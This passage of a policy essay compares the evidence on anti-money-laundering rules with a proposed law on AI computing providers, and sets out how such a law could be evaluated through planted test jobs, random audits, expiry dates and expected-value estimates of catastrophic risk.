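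The number of suspicious transaction reports, the European name for SARs, is a poor substitute for such studies. *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) used data from 28 EU countries, where the number of reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports had more laundering convictions in later years, but the connection was too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers removed trends common to all the countries.

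Laundering convictions are also only one possible benefit. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nazzari and Aziani, who found that many of the criminal cases prompted by Italian reports concerned other offenses.

### Four goals with different evidence

Judge and Kashyap (2024) write in *Anti-Money Laundering: Opportunities for Improvement* that the American system "seems far from effective", though they grant that its effectiveness is hard to measure. A fairer judgment depends on which goal is being considered.

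| Goal | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent crime or laundering | Deposits grew more slowly in Colombia's drug regions | A measured fall in crime, or proof that the money didn't just move |
| Detect laundering | 31% more cases in countries under evaluation | The number of cases nobody detected |
| Trace money afterwards | Thousands of convictions with a linked report; the recovery of the Bitfinex bitcoins | The number of cases that would have failed without the records |
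| Punish firms | Penalties of billions of dollars against TD Bank, Danske and others | Evidence that other firms behaved better as a result |

The evidence for tracing is fairly good. Even a University of Maryland study that harshly criticizes banks' controls credits their reports with helping police catch drug dealers, according to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. The government can clearly punish firms, but punishment benefits the public only if it makes firms more careful or compensates someone.

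The case for compute rules depends more on prevention than the case for banking rules does, and prevention is where the evidence from banking is weakest. Police who trace stolen bitcoins can return them, but if someone uses a rented cluster to help design a pathogen and releases it, the provider's records can only help police find out who did it.

### Building the evaluation into a compute law

Pol complains that AML rules never had a specific, measurable target for reducing crime. A compute law could set measurable targets before it takes effect. For example, it could require the responsible office to learn of every training run above 10^26 operations within ten days of the run crossing that threshold, and to identify the users of at least 95% of the AI computing capacity at covered providers.

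The second target is measurable because providers know how many chips they have installed, whereas nobody knows how much money criminals launder. If providers have the equivalent of 2 million H100s and can name a verified user for 1.7 million, coverage is 85%, and the office can investigate the other 300,000. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centers, so the office should publish a separate estimate for those.

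**A baseline** has to be measured before the duties begin, because nobody can reconstruct it later. In the year before, the government could collect coverage figures and use test customers, like those in the shell-company experiment, to see how many providers already notice a false customer. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, used a similar approach to test how banks respond to requests for anonymous access. A compute regulator would need the consent of each provider's senior management, who would have to keep the tests secret from the staff.

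Suppose the regulator plants 60 split training jobs before the law takes effect and 60 similar ones a year later. Providers notice 12 of the first group (20%) and 36 of the second (60%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. At $10,000 each, the 120 jobs would cost $1.2 million.

The law might not be the cause of any improvement, however, since Microsoft and others are introducing their own checks. The regulator could choose at random which medium-sized providers must comply six months later, and plant jobs at both groups in the meantime. If the late starters improve just as much, the law probably wasn't the cause.

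Planted jobs can't imitate the largest training runs, because renting that many chips would cost too much. To test detection of those runs, the regulator could add invented customers and usage logs to a copy of the provider's records and see whether the provider's software and staff notice them. Real evaders may know tricks that the testers haven't thought of, so these tests probably overstate how often real evaders would be caught.

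**Random audits** would help find what the tests miss. The IRS estimates unpaid taxes partly by auditing randomly chosen returns, including ones that look fine. A compute regulator could do the same with customers whom no provider has flagged. If it investigates 200 of 10,000 such customers and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% are a problem, though that could still mean up to 150 customers. At $20,000 each, the 200 audits would cost $4 million.

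The office should also record whether anyone read each report, questioned the customer or took action, and how long each step took. It should publish the totals every year. Keeping these records is far easier with a few dozen reports than with the millions that FinCEN receives, especially if the office starts with the first report. Most of the published figures on AML results come from the agencies responsible for those results, so a compute law should require someone else, such as GAO, to check the figures and run the tests.

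**An expiry date** would give Congress a reason to read the results. The law could lapse after five years unless Congress renews it, with an independent evaluation due a year earlier. The law should define failure in advance, such as a detection rate below 40% or a median delay of more than 30 days between a report and a decision. Congress may let a useful law lapse for unrelated reasons, as happened in 2025 to the law on sharing information about cyberattacks. A short automatic extension while Congress debates the evaluation would reduce that risk.

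### When the harm may never happen

Criminals launder money every day, so a large enough study could in principle detect a change in how much they launder. But a catastrophe caused by a model trained on rented chips may not happen in any given decade, with or without a rule.

Suppose that the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year without the rule and 0.5% with it. The chance of getting through ten years safely is then:

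- without the rule: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%
- with the rule: 0.995^10 ≈ 95%

Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule works, even though it halves the risk. A run without a catastrophe would have to last about 600 years to be 20 times as likely with the rule as without it. A catastrophe would not be conclusive either, since one could happen despite a good rule.

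Preventing a single catastrophe could still pay for the rule many times over. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the rule costs $200 million a year, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. This argument doesn't work for AML rules, because most individual laundering cases do limited damage.

The trouble with this argument is that it can justify almost any rule, since nobody can prove that a measure does not reduce a small risk by one in 5,000. Some measures could even raise the risk by driving customers to providers that the government can't observe. To be convincing, supporters have to show how the rule would stop an attempt and how likely each step is to work. For example, with the same 1% yearly risk:

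| Step | Office acts quickly | Office acts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rents from a provider the law covers | 50% | 50% |
| The provider notices and reports it | 60% | 60% |
| The office stops the run in time | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of stopping an attempt | 9% | 1.5% |
| Expected yearly benefit | $900 million | $150 million |

At a cost of $200 million a year, the rule is worth having in the first case but not the second. The 1%, the $1 trillion and the share of dangerous developers who would use a covered provider are guesses, and will probably remain so. But planted cases can measure how often providers notice, and exercises with the office's own staff can measure how quickly it acts. Those results would be available within a year or two, early enough to fix the slow step or drop the rule.
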